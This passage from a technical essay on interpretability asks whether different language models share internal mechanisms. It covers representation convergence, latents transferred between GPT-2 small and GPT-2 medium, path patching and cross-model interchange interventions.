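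The trend with model strength also weakened. Among the 55 language models that Koepke and colleagues tested, recent ones agreed with the vision model less closely than their results on reasoning benchmarks would predict. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) had already questioned the evidence. As Koepke and colleagues summarise it, some common similarity scores depend on network size, and correcting for this removes most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry but leaves the agreement between nearest neighbours.

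This challenge is about comparisons between text and images, and it leaves the similarity between language models largely intact. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same category, such as different photos of one breed of dog, and compared how the models arranged them. The arrangements correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. This close agreement on fine distinctions helps explain why linear maps between language models work.

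But even full convergence would show only that models place the same things near each other. The two small networks place their four inputs identically after the layer that computes the answer, so they would agree perfectly on any measure that compares this geometry. Such agreement is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that different mechanisms would tend to produce different geometry.

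### Features that keep their function

Chen and colleagues transferred a few latents with known functions from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which gives some evidence about what a feature does inside the model as well as what it represents.

Two of them were entropy features, which change the model's confidence. Just before predicting a word, GPT-2 rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length. Adding a long vector orthogonal to every word's unembedding vector therefore shrinks every word's score. If only two words are possible and their scores are 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. If the added vector doubles the activation's length, the scores become 2 and 1, and the first word's probability drops to 73%.

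Chen and colleagues identified these latents by two properties: the vectors are long, and much of each one lies in the 2% of directions that affect word scores least. The transferred versions kept both properties, which is informative because the map was fitted only to predict activations and had no information about word scores. However, the result concerns the last step, which is the same by design in both models, and doesn't show that the same mechanism determines when each model is unsure. To test the function itself, one would change the transferred latent's strength in GPT-2 medium and see whether the model's confidence changes accordingly.

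The third latent was an attention-deactivation feature. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and this latent switches one off by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. To find it, Chen and colleagues scored every pair of a latent and a later head for how strongly they might interact. They then removed only the latent's contribution to one head's input at the current token and measured how much less the head attended to the marker. The transferred latent passed the same test on a head in GPT-2 medium.

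The feature may have the opposite effect in the same model, activating attention, because each head reads the residual stream through its own weights, so a single direction can switch one head off and another on. In that case, the map determines the feature's direction in GPT-2 medium, but the model's learned heads determine its effect. Alternatively, the map may have blended the feature with a different one. The share of the latent's vector that barely affects word scores rose from 0.27 to 0.77. Chen and colleagues describe this share as preserved, but a near tripling suggests that the direction changed considerably.

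Chance could also explain part of the result. About 72 heads come after the latent's layer in GPT-2 small and about 224 in GPT-2 medium. With so many heads, it isn't surprising to find one that a given latent switches off and another that it switches on. The result would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if random carried latents rarely passed the same search.

### Tests of the steps themselves

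To find out whether two models compute a concept alike, one has to look at the layers before the transfer. Because the residual stream is a sum, a native probe's score splits exactly into contributions from the token's starting vector and from each component $c$ in the earlier layers:

$$w^\top h = w^\top h_0 + \sum_c w^\top o_c,$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $o_c$ is what component $c$ added. One can then disable the largest contributors in each model and record which texts lose the feature. The comparison should use those texts, because head 5 of layer 8 in one model has no natural counterpart in the other. For the two small networks, the lists would contain (1,1) in one case and (0,1) in the other. Other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that a component was irrelevant.

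An easier version of the test requires only texts in which the possible cues conflict, and no access to individual components. Suppose again that A recognizes French by its short words and B by its accents. We then apply A's probe to A's activations on these texts and the transferred probe to B's.

| Text | Short French words | Accents | A's probe | Carried probe in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary French | Yes | Yes | High | High |
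| French typed without accents | Yes | No | High | Low |
| English menu with "crème brûlée" and "pâté" | No | Yes | Low | High |

The two probes agree on ordinary French, which makes up nearly all the French in a typical test set, and disagree on the other two rows. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* uses the same idea to separate colour from shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading results to a limitation of ordinary stitching, which tests whether the second network can use the activations but not which inputs produce them. If deleting the accents leaves A's activations unchanged but alters B's, the two models are invariant to different things, and a stitch evaluated only on the final answer may not reveal this.

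Path patching is the relevant method for the layers after the transfer. It changes what one component passes to another while leaving every other route alone. Chen and colleagues used it to study the attention-deactivation latent. Applying it to a French steering vector in both models would show which routes carry the vector's effect. In A, most of the effect might pass through a head that copies information about the prompt's language to each new word, while in B the vector might raise the scores of French words directly. Both models would answer in French, but disabling the copying heads would change only A's answer. Researchers should choose the routes on some texts and measure their effects on others, because one of hundreds of heads could appear important by chance.

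The most demanding test is to swap a single variable between the models. The version within one model, an interchange intervention, is the one that Sutter and colleagues used. In the sentences about Anna and Ben, one variable might record whether the answer is the first or the second person mentioned. Suppose A reads "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the answer is the first person, and B reads "Carl and Dana found a mango. Carl gave it to", where the answer is the second. One maps A's activation into B's space and replaces only the part that holds this variable:

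$$h_B' = h_B - P h_B + P(M h_A + b).$$

Here $P$ keeps the directions that store the variable in B and removes everything else. B's next word then shows what the swap did:

- **Carl** means that B received A's value, "first person", and applied it to its own sentence.
- **Dana** means that the swap had no effect.
- **Anna** means that the swap also carried A's names, so it moved more than the variable.

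A swap is much less likely to succeed by accident than a steering vector, because it has to produce one specific answer for each pair of sentences, while a steering vector only has to push the output in the right direction on average. The map should still be linear and fitted on other text, for the reasons given above.

Swapping only the final answer would not distinguish the two small networks, because the answer transfers perfectly between their streams. The swap has to include the intermediate variables. Network 1 computes whether both inputs are 1 in its second hidden unit, and network 2 has no hidden unit where one could write that value. A probe could miss this difference. The quantity $(a+b-y)/2$ equals 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so a probe can read this variable along a single direction in network 2's stream, even though network 2 never uses it to compute the answer.

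All of this requires guessing which variables the models compute. This is feasible for a short task with a known algorithm, like choosing between two names, but it is much less clear which intermediate variables to swap for a concept like truthfulness.
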